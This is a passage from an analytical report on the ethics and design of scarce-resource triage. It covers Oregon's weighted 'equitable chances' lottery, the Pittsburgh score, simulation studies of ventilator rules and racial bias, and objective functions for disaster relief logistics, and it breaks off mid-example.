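Showing each person only one version is a strength, because nobody's view of the lottery could depend on having just read about the alternative. But the physicians in the other version are impartial experts who also aim at the greatest benefit, so a designer can't tell from the 24-point gap whether respondents trusted experts, wanted to maximise benefit or disliked leaving the matter to chance. Every nurse in the lottery also had the same chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about a weighted lottery, in which some groups have a higher chance, and none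 about how much higher that chance should be.

Earlier work that Thomas and colleagues review also suggests that people's views on fairness can be hard to turn into a policy. In a set of experiments with Dutch students, 36% thought it fair to decide by coin flip which of two patients got the only hospital bed. Most considered the two patients equally deserving, yet only 17% chose to flip the coin, and the rest picked a patient. A designer would therefore get different answers depending on whether they asked these students about fairness or inferred their values from their choices. Another study, covering thousands of people, found opinion polarised, with one large group wanting extensive triage and another wanting none. Averaging the two groups' views would produce a policy that few people in either would support.

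Even a precise and stable survey result would show only what people will accept. A majority might be willing to give less weight to a minority's lives, and the size of that majority would not justify it. Surveys are more useful when officials can defend a rule on other grounds and want to know whether the public will think it fair and where they will have to explain it.

### Oregon's search for a rule

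Committees and public agencies can explain why they chose a number, while a survey average comes without reasons. Oregon spent four years trying to set one through committees and agencies. Templeton (2021), in *Oregon Health Authority punts question of how to ration care*, reports that the state guidelines in force when Covid-19 arrived aimed to save the most lives and years of life. They recommended excluding people with some terminal illnesses, such as metastatic cancer, from critical care. In May 2020 Disability Rights Oregon, a nonprofit watchdog, filed a federal civil rights complaint, and the Oregon Health Authority dropped the guidelines that September.

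Ethicists and critical care doctors in the Portland area had meanwhile met 15 times and drafted a replacement. It ranked patients mainly by their chance of surviving to hospital discharge. Its tiebreakers favoured patients likely to live more than six months and patients at an earlier stage of life. The agency didn't adopt the draft. Instead, it published principles in December 2020 telling hospitals to ignore age, disability and existing conditions, to use short-term prognosis only, and to consider random selection when two patients scored the same.

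The agency had also suggested using the ADI to offset the disadvantage that triage rules create for people with more chronic illness. In August 2021, as the delta variant filled intensive care units, a group of ethicists and doctors wrote to ask the agency how to do this. They did not question the index itself, whose flaws Petterson had not yet published. Templeton reports that the agency never replied. The interim tool that followed gave disadvantaged patients no priority. According to OPB's *Oregon announces long-awaited crisis care standards for hospitals as COVID-19 numbers rise* (2022), hospitals were to rank patients by their likelihood of short-term survival. In a tie, a patient already receiving the treatment normally kept it, and otherwise the choice was random.

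In May 2022 the agency convened an advisory committee, which had 25 members by the end, including doctors, hospital managers, disability advocates and people from community organisations. The committee considered six options: clinicians' prognosis, the SOFA score of organ failure, "equitable chances" (a lottery weighted by disadvantage), priority for essential workers, priority for people who could go on to save others (the "multiplier effect"), and priority for people at an earlier stage of life. In a closing survey, 16 members recommended particular options (Oregon Health Authority, *Oregon Resource Allocation Advisory Committee Final Report*, 2023).

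| Option | Members in favour | Members against |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' prognosis | 14 | None reported |
| Priority for disadvantage | 11, of whom 9 chose equitable chances | 2, against equitable chances |
| Priority by occupation | 7 | 2, against the multiplier effect |
| Earlier stage of life | 3 | 6 |
| SOFA score | 2 | 7 |

The committee held its last scheduled meeting in June 2023 without reaching consensus. The 11 out of 16 who supported some priority to the disadvantaged were fewer than half of the 25 members, and they disagreed about the method. Two wanted to adjust patients' priority scores using the ADI instead of holding a lottery. Some members complained that physicians and hospital administrators had too much influence. Others thought the agency had biased the responses by attaching warnings to the SOFA and stage-of-life options in its consultation paper.

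The agency therefore had to decide, and it released a draft for comment in August 2024. It issued the final guidance that December, according to OHSU (2025), the state's academic medical centre. The Oregon Health Authority's official web page, *Crisis Care Guidance*, lists it as the current version.

### How "equitable chances" works

Under the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Crisis Care Guidance draft* (2024), a triage team estimates each patient's chance of surviving to leave hospital if given the scarce resource, and places the patient in one of four groups: 90% or more, 50 to 89%, 11 to 49%, and less than 10%. No group includes a chance of exactly 10%, a gap that a programmer would have to fix. The team then pauses to check for bias. Groups with a higher chance of survival get priority. If a group has more patients than there are ventilators, anyone already on a ventilator keeps it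 and a weighted lottery decides among the rest.

Each patient's weight depends on the deprivation score of their address, from 1 to 10, and on the agency's published figures for how severely the current emergency is affecting people with each score. If people with a score of 10 are dying at three times the rate of people with a score of 1, a patient with a score of 10 gets three times the weight. That patient's chance is then three times that of a patient with a score of 1, but only when the lottery is for a single ventilator. The presentation describes this as tripling the patient's chances, which is true only in that relative sense. With one ventilator and two patients weighted 3 and 1, the first patient's chance is 75%, up from 50% in an equal lottery.

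Extra weight matters less as supply improves. Oregon Health Authority's *Request for Public Input* (2023) gives an example with two ventilators for three patients, two of whom get 25% extra weight. If the software draws names one after another, each favoured patient has a 69.8% chance and the third has 60.3%, compared with 66.7% for everyone in an equal lottery.

The lottery favors the worse off much less strongly than a priority weight in a social welfare function does. When two patients stand to gain equally, the worse-off patient gets the ventilator every time under any weight above 1, whereas the lottery always leaves the other patient a chance.

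Oregon's weights are based on data, but making them proportional to death rates is an ethical choice. The weight is the ratio of death rates raised to the power 1, and a designer could instead raise the ratio to the power 0.5 or 2, just as α does with wellbeing levels. The consultation paper offered a flat 20% extra weight for scores of 8 to 10 as an alternative. The death rates also describe neighbourhoods, not the patients in the lottery. A district may have more deaths because more of its residents catch the virus, but someone who has caught it and needs a ventilator no longer faces that risk. The weighting makes most sense as ex ante priority for communities that faced worse odds from the start.

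The survival groups probably matter more than the weights. Suppose two patients in the second group need the same ventilator, and neither would survive without it. One has an 89% chance of surviving with it and comes from the least deprived tenth. The other has a 50% chance, comes from the most deprived tenth, and has triple weight.

| Rule | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Better prognosis first | 0.89 |
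| Equal lottery | 0.695 |
| Lottery weighted 3 to 1 | 0.598 |

Two thirds of the loss comes from treating an 89% and a 50% chance of survival as a tie, and one third from the extra weight for disadvantage. The consultation paper proposed one broad group, from 11% to 89%, on the grounds that clinicians predict survival well at the extremes and poorly in between. Some committee members objected that this was too wide, and the draft splits the group at 50%, where predictions are least reliable. A patient judged to have a 49% chance now loses to one judged to have a 50% chance, however disadvantaged she is.

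Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary* lists the changes between the draft and the final guidance, none of which alters the four groups. The final guidance also keeps the lottery, but uses national ADI percentiles instead of deciles within Oregon, since hospitals will also treat patients from other states. Ranking within a state always puts a tenth of its neighbourhoods in the most deprived tenth. In a state where homes are expensive, far fewer may be in the most deprived tenth nationally, because the published index depends so heavily on house prices.

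Commenters asked what hospitals should do if no data exist for the emergency, as is likely in the first days after an earthquake. They also pointed out that hospitals don't have to use the guidance. But a state rule requires hospitals to record each triaged patient's address, race, disability, priority and outcome, so an auditor could at least check afterwards what a hospital had done.

### What the law rules out

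No US statute sets the α a hospital must use. The law mostly limits which facts can count against a patient, and disability law has had the most effect on triage. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibit discrimination against disabled people in healthcare. In March 2020, as Templeton reports, the federal health department's civil rights office warned that hospitals may not deny care based on stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgements of a person's worth based on disability or age. In 2024 the department added a rule under section 504 against using measures that discount the value of extending a life because of disability. A planner that scores an extra year in a wheelchair at 0.85 and rations care on that basis is clearly open to legal challenge.

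Triage teams can still use predicted survival. Disability Rights Oregon accepted that a team could consider disability or age where either affects short-term survival, provided the team assesses each patient individually and relies on medical evidence. Its complaint was about the use of long-term life expectancy and existing illnesses, which it said would also harm Black, Latino and Native American patients. Oregon's final guidance also says hospitals should not routinely use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness partly by speech, because it can give lower scores to people who already had a disability. A tiebreaker based on stage of life is riskier, and the agency warned in its consultation paper that such a tiebreaker could count as age discrimination.

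Race is harder to use openly. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital, and courts apply their strictest test to any government rule that classifies people by race. In its 2023 decision on admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, the Supreme Court rejected remedying the general effects of past discrimination as a justification. A planner that gave Black patients extra weight would be very unlikely to survive a legal challenge. Weights based on neighbourhood deprivation are safer because they apply to every resident. The ADI, which has no measure of race, is safer than the Social Vulnerability Index, which counts minority status directly. A challenger could still argue that officials chose the index as a stand-in for race, and could quote their statements about racial equity.

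The law gives less help to patients harmed by a rule that is neutral on paper. Since 2001, private individuals have had to show intentional discrimination to sue under Title VI over a policy's unequal effects. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing liability for such effects. A designer could therefore face more legal risk for openly correcting a racial disparity than for leaving it alone, though this difference in enforcement does not show which policy is fairer.

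### Whether triage should correct injustice

Oregon's committee split over whether triage should aim to worsen, maintain or reduce health inequities. Many members wanted to reduce them, arguing that no option is neutral because ranking by survival alone favours people whose earlier advantages kept them healthy. Other members replied that doctors trying to save lives shouldn't have to undo society's prejudices, and that by the time a patient needs a ventilator it is too late to try. They also objected that nobody has validated neighbourhood scores for individual patients, and would reserve those scores for population health planning.

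The objection about individual patients is strong, since many people in a deprived area are not deprived themselves. The objection about undoing injustice has less force against a prioritarian, who gives a patient extra weight because her life has gone badly, whether through injustice or bad luck. Someone who rejects correcting injustice at the bedside still has to explain why the patient's level of wellbeing shouldn't count.

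Correcting a biased prediction is separate from deciding how much priority to give the worst off. A utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to correct it, because removing the error saves more lives, and doing so doesn't require anyone to decide what society owes the disadvantaged. The consultation paper cites evidence that the SOFA score underestimates Black patients' chances of survival and overestimates white patients' chances. It reports that White and Lo, who led the widely used Pittsburgh triage guideline, have dropped the score, and that a review by Hick, Hanfling and colleagues cautions against using it.

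The agency eventually changed the goal from reducing health inequities, in its 2023 consultation paper, to saving lives and "not worsening health inequities", in its 2024 draft. A tiebreaker may fail to achieve even the second of these new aims. Suppose untreated chronic illness has lowered one patient's chance of survival from 55% to 45%. She drops from the second group to the third, so the lottery can help her only if a ventilator is left over after everyone in the second group has received one. Adjusting the scores themselves, as two committee members wanted, could have helped her, but it would have meant passing over some patients with better odds. If those members had stated a value of r, they would have had to quantify that trade-off.

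## Writing priority into hospital triage rules

Hospital triage rules rarely state a value for α or r. Designers usually give priority to the worst off through points in a score, tie-breakers, weighted lotteries or reserved shares of the supply. Each of these still creates a priority weight, which can be far from what the designers intended.

| Device | Example | Weight it creates |
|---|---|---|
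| Points | One point off the score of anyone from a deprived area | Equal to whatever else is worth a point, such as a lower risk of death |
| Tie-breaker | The younger of two patients with equal scores goes first | None until scores are equal, then absolute |
| Weighted lottery | Two entries instead of one | About double the chance, but no guarantee |
| Reserved share | Three of ten ventilators for people from deprived areas | Varies with who else is waiting |

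Point scores are the most common way to set triage priority in the United States. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than half of the states adopted a point score for ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nineteen states used the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades. A score that gives points for different reasons fixes how much each reason counts relative to the others. If one point separates patients with a 20% risk of death from patients with a 40% risk, and a deprived address is also worth one point, the address offsets a difference of 20 percentage points in the risk of death.

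A tie-breaker matters more when the score has fewer steps. It would seldom be used on a scale with a hundred steps but may decide most cases on a scale with three. A weighted lottery, such as Oregon's "equitable chances", is a milder way to give priority than points or a tie-breaker.

### Reserving part of the supply

Pathak and colleagues, economists who design allocation systems, trace many of the failures of triage rules to hospitals' use of a single ranking of patients for every ventilator. Minnesota and New York considered giving health workers priority but dropped the idea because the workers might take every ventilator in a severe shortage. A single list can't favour a group for some ventilators without favouring it for all of them. It also can't guarantee a group any particular share of the supply, because each patient's place depends only on that patient's own characteristics.

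In a reserve system, officials divide the supply into categories, decide how many units each category gets, and write a separate priority order for each. An ordinary priority list is a reserve system with only one category. Pathak and colleagues require, at a minimum, that units go only to eligible patients, that no unit stays idle while someone eligible for it waits, and that no patient goes without a unit while someone lower in a category's order receives one from that category. The hospital can then publish the lowest-ranked patient to receive a unit in each category, so that people who missed out can check the result.

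Many patients will qualify for both a reserved unit and an open one, and the outcome then depends on which units the hospital fills first. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators for twenty patients and ranks the patients by their chance of survival. Eight of the patients come from deprived areas, and they rank 3rd, 6th, 9th, 12th, 13th, 15th, 17th and 19th. The hospital reserves three ventilators for these eight.

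| Method | Patients who get a ventilator | Number from deprived areas |
|---|---|---|
| Single list | 1 to 10 | 3 |
| Reserved ventilators first | 1 to 10 | 3 |
| Open ventilators first | 1 to 7, 9, 12 and 13 | 5 |

If the hospital fills the reserved ventilators first, the reserve has no effect, because they go to patients 3, 6 and 9, who would have had ventilators anyway. Filling the open ones first means that two more people from deprived areas get treatment instead of patients 8 and 10. A committee could vote for a 30% reserve without realising that its effect depends on the order in which the software fills the ventilators. Pathak and colleagues warn of this kind of unintended consequence.

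Reserves also imply weights. Suppose a reserve gives a ventilator to patient 13, who has a 50% chance of survival with it, rather than patient 8, who has a 70% chance. If neither would live without one, the hospital is counting patient 13's survival at least 1.4 times as much as patient 8's. With other patients on the ward, the same reserve might imply a weight of 1.1 or 3. Reserves therefore suit designers who want to protect a group's share of the supply, but they are a poor way to apply a weight that a committee has already agreed on.

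Pathak and colleagues also object to point scores because saving lives and giving everyone a fair span of life have no common unit. That is true, but a hospital with one ventilator has to trade them off anyway. With a reserve, the hospital still makes that trade-off when it chooses how many ventilators to set aside.

### The Pittsburgh score

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) uses both points and tie-breakers. A triage team, separate from the doctors treating the patient, works out a score that is meant to run from 1 to 8. Patients with lower scores go first, and no diagnosis or age rules anybody out. Several hundred American hospitals had adopted a predecessor of this score by the start of the pandemic.

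| Consideration | Effect |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital | 1 point below 25%, 2 points for 25 to 49%, 3 points for 50 to 75%, 4 points above 75% |
| Death expected within a year from an end-stage condition | Add 4 points |
| Frontline essential worker | Subtract 1 point |
| Home in an area with an ADI score of 8, 9 or 10 | Subtract 1 point |
| Equal scores and a significant difference in age | Younger patient first |
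| Equal scores and similar ages | Random draw |

An earlier version named youth and essential work as tie-breakers without saying which came first. Turning essential work into a deduction settled that question.

The deduction for deprived areas has two justifications, both of which also came up in Oregon. Disadvantaged patients tend to arrive sicker, and some prediction scores overestimate Black patients' risk of dying. Better prediction would address only the second problem. The university has already replaced SOFA with LAPS2, a severity score that seems to be more accurate across racial groups, so the main reason for the deduction is now that disadvantaged patients tend to arrive sicker.

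To see what the deduction does, take three invented patients. None of them is an essential worker or has an end-stage condition.

| Patient | Age | ADI score | Risk of death | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72 | 3 | 20% | 1 point, first | 1 point, second |
| Ben | 50 | 9 | 35% | 2 points, third | 1 point, first |
| Carol | 30 | 2 | 30% | 2 points, second | 2 points, third |

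Ben moves from last to first because the deduction ties him with Anna and the age tie-breaker then puts him ahead of her. If nobody survives without a ventilator, the expected number of lives saved drops from 0.80 to 0.65 when there is one ventilator, but only from 1.50 to 1.45 when there are two. If Carol drove a bus, she would also have one point and would go first because she is the youngest.

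Here the hospital counts Ben's survival at least 1.23 times as much as Anna's (0.80/0.65), but the weight varies because each point covers a wide range of risk. A patient from a deprived area with a 26% chance of survival ties with someone from elsewhere who has a 74% chance, and gets priority if clearly younger, which implies a weight of about 2.8. Among the sickest patients, someone with a 5% chance could go ahead of someone with a 50% chance, a weight of 10. It is unlikely that anyone chose these weights deliberately.

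The four points for an end-stage condition matter much more than the correction. A patient with such a condition and a 90% chance of leaving hospital scores 5 and goes behind a patient without one who has a 20% chance and scores 4. But the score does not distinguish between a patient who will probably live three more years and one who will probably live thirty. The university set the cutoff at one year so that disabilities and diseases that shorten life would not lower a patient's priority.

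Programmers would find some gaps in these rules. An essential worker from a deprived area with a low risk of death would score −1, which is below the stated scale. If the software raises that score to 1, neither deduction helps the patients most likely to survive. The university also doesn't say how many years make an age difference "significant", although its example, a patient of 45 and one of 85, is an easy case.

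Hospitals may also sort the scores into three groups of 1 to 3, 4 to 5, and 6 to 8, which nearly removes the correction. Patients without an end-stage condition are already in the top group if their risk of death is 75% or less. The deduction for a deprived area moves only those above 75% into that group, so it helps only the patients least likely to live. Among patients with an end-stage condition, the deduction changes the group only for those who score 6.

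The correction also shares the faults of the ADI, which ranks areas largely by house prices. Petterson cites a study that found only a very weak relationship between the index and life expectancy in New York, Washington and San Francisco. A hospital in one of those cities could apply the deduction correctly and still miss many of the patients it is meant to help.

### Pennsylvania's antibody lottery

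In December 2021, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a system of 35 hospitals, learned that it would get 450 courses of an antibody drug that helps protect people with weak immune systems from Covid-19. More than 200,000 of its patients were potentially eligible. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC chose among them. UPMC rejected first come, first served and referral by doctors because both would probably have widened existing disparities. Instead, it searched its records and held a draw among the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems. Patients whose neighbourhoods scored 80 or more on the 100-point Area Deprivation Index (ADI) had two entries, and everyone else had one.

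The 1,800 patients from deprived areas therefore had about a 7.0% chance, and the others had about 3.6%. An equal lottery would have given everyone a 4.2% chance.

| Group | Share of eligible patients | Share of patients drawn | Share of patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived areas | 16.6% | 29.1% | 28.8% |
| Black patients | 7.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| White patients | 90.7% | 89.3% | 94.4% |

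The increase for deprived areas mostly confirms that the software worked, since doubling people's entries nearly doubles their share of the winners. Black patients gained less because 55% of them lived outside the areas that qualified for a second entry. They won 41 courses, compared with an average of 32 in simulated equal lotteries. An equal lottery could produce 41 by luck, but based on patients' addresses, a lottery with these weights would give Black patients about 39 on average, so the weighting probably did increase their share.

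Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, while 181 declined, 86 didn't respond to repeated calls and 46 turned out to be ineligible. Of the patients drawn, 29% of White patients got the drug but only 7% of Black patients did (3 out of 41). UPMC had opened 22 infusion centres, arranged transport, written plain-language scripts for the phone calls and offered some home injections, but Black patients still received a smaller share of the treatment than their share of the eligible population. The effect of a weight in the draw can easily be lost before patients are treated, so an auditor should count the people who were treated as well as the people who won.

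### Lives saved in simulated shortages

Researchers test ventilator rules on old patient records because no hospital would refuse people ventilators for a test. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) used 3,707 admissions of adults who went on a ventilator in one hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. To simulate one bed for every two patients, they paired patients at random and gave the bed to whoever ranked higher under the rule they were testing. Patients with a bed lived or died as they had in reality, and everyone else counted as dead. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each rule and compared the results with those of a lottery.

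| Rule | Basis for ranking | Extra lives saved per 1,000 patients | Extra life-years saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | Ten-year bands, youngest first | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado | SOFA bands, chronic illness and age | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| SOFA alone | Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York | Three SOFA bands | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland | Four SOFA bands and severe chronic illness | 8.5 | 423 |

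A lottery saved about 363 patients per thousand. In this set-up, a hospital that could foresee who would live would have saved about 100 more, so even the best rule achieved less than a third of that improvement. The rules mattered less in a mild shortage. With nine beds for every ten patients, age bands saved only about 5 more lives per thousand than a lottery.

New York's rule did worse than the exact SOFA score because its bands are so wide. In Rochester, 86% of patients had scores of 7 or less, which put them in the top band. Two patients chosen at random would be in the same band about three times in four, and the hospital would then have to draw lots. Some designers favour wide bands because they treat similar patients alike, but here they lost about 3.5 more lives per thousand than the exact score.

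Maryland's rule adds three points for an illness likely to kill within a year. Herington and colleagues had no doctors' forecasts, so they used a standard index of chronic illness. But in their regression, patients with higher scores on this index were slightly more likely to survive, after adjusting for age, SOFA and other factors. The extra points may therefore have counted against people who were going to live, and the result is weak evidence against a rule that uses real forecasts.

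In Rochester, the rule that saved the most lives also saved the most life-years, although commentators often assume that saving more lives means saving fewer life-years. Younger patients were more likely to survive and had longer to live. About 93% of patients under 25 survived, compared with 50% of those over 85. A utilitarian would therefore favour the young as readily as someone who thinks that people who have lived the fewest years are the worst off. The two could disagree in an epidemic that killed mainly young adults, and using age bands to set priority might then save fewer lives.

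### Conflicting findings on race

Critics have argued that triage scores give Black patients lower priority, and a study from Boston supports this. In April and May 2020, six hospitals scored their intensive care patients in case ventilators ran out, which never happened. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, analysed 498 of these scores, which combined SOFA with either chronic illness or life expectancy. Of the Black patients, 15.2% were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients.

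The finding is fragile because it rests on 12 Black patients, about six more than there would have been at the other patients' rate. The difference only just reaches statistical significance, and it is not significant when Black patients are compared with White patients alone. Neither SOFA nor the long-term forecasts differed significantly by race on their own. Covid-19 may explain part of the gap, because 72% of the Black patients had it, compared with 32% of the White patients. Priority did not differ by race among patients with the virus or among those without it.

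In Rochester most rules favoured Black and Hispanic patients. Under age bands, 60% of Black patients and 65% of Hispanic patients got a bed, compared with 47% of White patients. Under New York's rule the shares were almost equal. Black patients in Rochester were 56 on average, Hispanic patients 53 and White patients 64, whereas in Boston Black and White patients were about the same age. Rochester's Black and Hispanic patients also had slightly lower SOFA scores when they went on a ventilator. Herington and colleagues suspect that their hospitals, which belong to one of two large systems in the area, did not see a typical mix of patients. A third study, Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues' *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (2021), found no significant differences by race or ethnicity in two Florida hospitals. Which groups a rule favours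 seems to depend heavily on who comes to the hospital, so a hospital can't rely on another city's results.

Herington and colleagues argue that choosing New York's rule for the sake of racial equality would be levelling down. Compared with that rule, age bands save about 86 more Black patients and 133 more Hispanic patients per thousand, but about 9 fewer White patients per thousand. The choice is therefore a very lopsided trade-off between groups, and not quite the situation in Parfit's objection, where equality benefits nobody.

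Comparing the share of each group at each priority level can also miss bias in a score. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports almost the same distribution of SOFA scores for Black and White patients, based on the records of 95,549 patients at 118 American hospitals. But Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score. In the top priority band of one widely copied rule, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. One likely cause is that the kidney part of the score uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with equally healthy kidneys.

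Miller and colleagues found that allowing Black patients two extra SOFA points equalised death rates among the patients who qualified for treatment. By this measure, the rule wrongly denied top priority in up to 15.6% of Black patients' admissions. That figure is for a severe shortage, when only the top band gets treatment; in a mild shortage it was 2.3%.

The higher figure may be an overestimate. The death rate among everyone who qualifies includes many patients with very low scores, who would get treatment under any version of the rule. Before adjustment, Black patients had significantly higher survival only at scores of 0 to 3 and 5, all inside the top band. The relevant test for rationing is whether patients just below the cutoff would have done better than those just above it. Black patients in these records were also nearly eight years younger on average, and SOFA does not include age.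 Some of the bias remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, so youth cannot be the whole explanation.

*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, another study of patients with Covid-19, also found higher SOFA scores among Black patients but no significant difference in deaths. Together, these results make a good case for replacing or recalibrating SOFA.

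### Testing the corrections in Atlanta

In *Evaluating Approaches to Improve Equity in Critical Care Resource Allocation*, Ross-Driscoll, Esper and colleagues (2021) tested two changes, both part of the Pittsburgh score. They used SOFA and doctors' forecasts of one- and five-year survival to score 3,246 intensive care patients at four Atlanta hospitals. Just over half of the patients were Black. The researchers then either subtracted a point for patients from deprived areas or dropped the five-year forecast. The table shows how many patients would have moved into the high-priority group if its cutoff were a score of 3 or less.

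| Change | White patients who moved up | Black patients who moved up | Black share of those who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a point for deprived areas | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| Drop the five-year forecast | 197 | 236 | 55% |

The deduction was better targeted, but it moved only 2% of patients, because one point matters only to patients just above the cutoff. Dropping the forecast moved almost seven times as many, but it moved about 13% of White patients and 14% of Black patients, so their relative positions hardly changed. Neither change significantly affected the racial distribution of priority, which was already nearly even. Doctors' forecasts were also missing for more than a third of the patients.

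A designer could make the deduction larger to increase its effect, though Ross-Driscoll and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried other weights. A designer could also use a finer scale, which would put more people close to a cutoff.

### Untreated patients and reassessment

The Boston and Rochester simulations assume that nobody survives without a ventilator. Riviello and colleagues think this is reasonable for their patients, because by then doctors were using ventilators only after other treatments had failed. In general, though, the assumption equates a patient's chance of survival on a ventilator with the benefit of receiving one, and the two may differ. Suppose a ventilator would raise one patient's chance of survival from 50% to 90% and another's from 5% to 60%. A rule that ranks by prognosis treats the first patient, and a simulation with this assumption counts that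 as saving 0.90 expected lives instead of 0.60. The ventilator would actually help the second patient more, raising their chance by 55 percentage points instead of 40. The simulations may therefore exaggerate how much a hospital gains by treating the patients with the best odds.

They are also based on care during a period when every patient had a ventilator. Some patients died because their families or doctors decided to stop treatment, and in the records these deaths look like failures of the ventilator. Missing laboratory results usually count as normal, which can make a very sick patient seem healthier. Riviello and colleagues compared their score with a lottery in the same way. The score saved 15 more of 244 patients than the lottery when 30 had to go without a ventilator, but when 140 had to go without, it saved 12 more, and the difference was not statistically significant.

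Real triage also continues after the first decision. Under most rules, the hospital gives each patient a trial period on the ventilator and can then withdraw it from anyone who is getting much worse. How many ventilators this frees depends on how long those patients would have kept them. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied two guidelines to patients without Covid-19. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9%, and the two groups contained substantially different people. These patients had needed a ventilator for only two to three days, so turning them away would have freed less capacity than one would expect from their numbers.

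*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates these later decisions as well. It follows 2,365 patients whom one New York City health system put on ventilators in spring 2020. Rationing begins when patients need more than 250 ventilators, or 95% of the system's supply before the pandemic. Each morning the program decides who gets a ventilator, who keeps one and who loses one. Walsh and colleagues ran it 10,000 times for each of eight strategies: a lottery, first come first served, New York's rule, an improved version of that rule, and the rules from Maryland, Pennsylvania, California and Saskatchewan. They also tested what happens if some patients who are denied a ventilator or lose one survive.

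The Pennsylvania strategy is a version of the Pittsburgh score that runs from −1 to 8, so both deductions count in full. It includes the one-point deduction for deprived areas but uses SOFA, because the researchers could not reproduce the newer mortality estimates from their records. Their paper describes the method but gives no survival or equity results, which they plan to publish separately. Until then, hospitals cannot learn from this simulation whether the deduction for deprived areas would lead to more deaths, or how many.

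## Distributing relief supplies after a disaster

A relief planner decides which places to supply, how much to send and in what order, whereas triage rules rank patients who have already reached a hospital. Sending a load to one village makes another wait. *A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Song and Eksioglu, 2020) describes how the US Federal Emergency Management Agency moves supplies from eight permanent distribution centres to temporary bases near the disaster, then to staging areas, and finally to local points where people collect them.

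The planner has to cope with too few vehicles, damaged roads and poor estimates of who needs what. It also has to plan over several deliveries, because the harm of leaving a village out today depends on how long it has already waited and when the next truck will come. Aid can end up very unevenly distributed. After the Turkish earthquakes of February 2023, the provinces of Hatay and Adıyaman had large unmet needs while Maraş and Gaziantep were better supplied (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025, *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution*).

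### What five objectives do to a remote village

Suppose a depot has 1,000 daily water rations for a town of 1,800 people and a village of 200 at the end of a damaged road.

| Plan | Rations for the town | Rations for the village | Town's need met | Village's need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town only | 1,000 | 0 | 56% | 0% |
| Equal shares | 900 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Village first | 800 | 200 | 44% | 100% |

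If a planner must send out every ration at the lowest delivery cost, it will send them all to the town that is cheapest to reach. Some designers add a fixed penalty for each place left out. But Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, point out that if the penalty is low, the planner will still skip places that are expensive to reach.

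Under all three plans, 1,000 people go without, so an objective that minimises total unmet demand ranks the plans equally. If the planner breaks the tie by delivery cost, the town gets everything. The objective also doesn't account for how long people have waited, and planners that use it often assume a later delivery can make up for missed rations. But as Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras note, someone who has gone three days without water can't drink three days' worth when the truck arrives.

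A planner that maximizes the lowest fill rate (the share of a place's need that is met) meets the same share of need in the village and the town. This protects the village however small it is, but gives it no priority for having waited longer than the town.

Gini-type penalties also favour equal shares. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, where everyone gets the same, to 1, where inequality is greatest. Mostajabdaveh and colleagues add a closely related measure, the average difference in unmet need between any two people, to the average unmet need. The other two plans tie on this measure, since each leaves a gap of 56 percentage points between town and village. The penalty is therefore the same whether the village gets nothing or is supplied in full. It is also smaller when the village is smaller. With 200 villagers, 18% of all pairs consist of one villager and one townsperson, but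 with 20 villagers only 2% do, so neglecting them would add little to the penalty.

The fifth objective, deprivation cost, depends on how long the village and the town have each gone without supplies. Each ration prevents more harm in the place that has waited longer, so that place comes first.

### How deprivation cost works

*On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models* (Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues, 2013) defines deprivation cost as the economic value of the suffering caused by lacking a good or service. This cost grows faster than the length of the wait because people cope much better with a brief shortage than a long one. *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs* (van Steenbergen, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2023) uses a curve from Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras in which the cost per person after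 t hours without supplies is e^(0.065t) − 1. That is about 3.8 after 24 hours and 21.6 after 48, nearly six times as high.

Holguín-Veras and colleagues recommend minimising social cost, which is the sum of logistics cost and deprivation cost. In the version that Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras developed, it has three parts:

Social cost = logistics cost + deprivation cost at each delivery + deprivation cost still outstanding at the end

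Without the last part, a place that never received a delivery would add nothing to the total. If there are enough supplies to meet every need on time, both deprivation terms disappear and the planner looks only for the cheapest routes.

Suppose two villages are the same size. Village A has lacked water for 24 hours and village B for 6. A truck can supply one now, and the other will get water 12 hours later. For simplicity, let the cost per person be e^(0.1t), where t is the number of hours without water.

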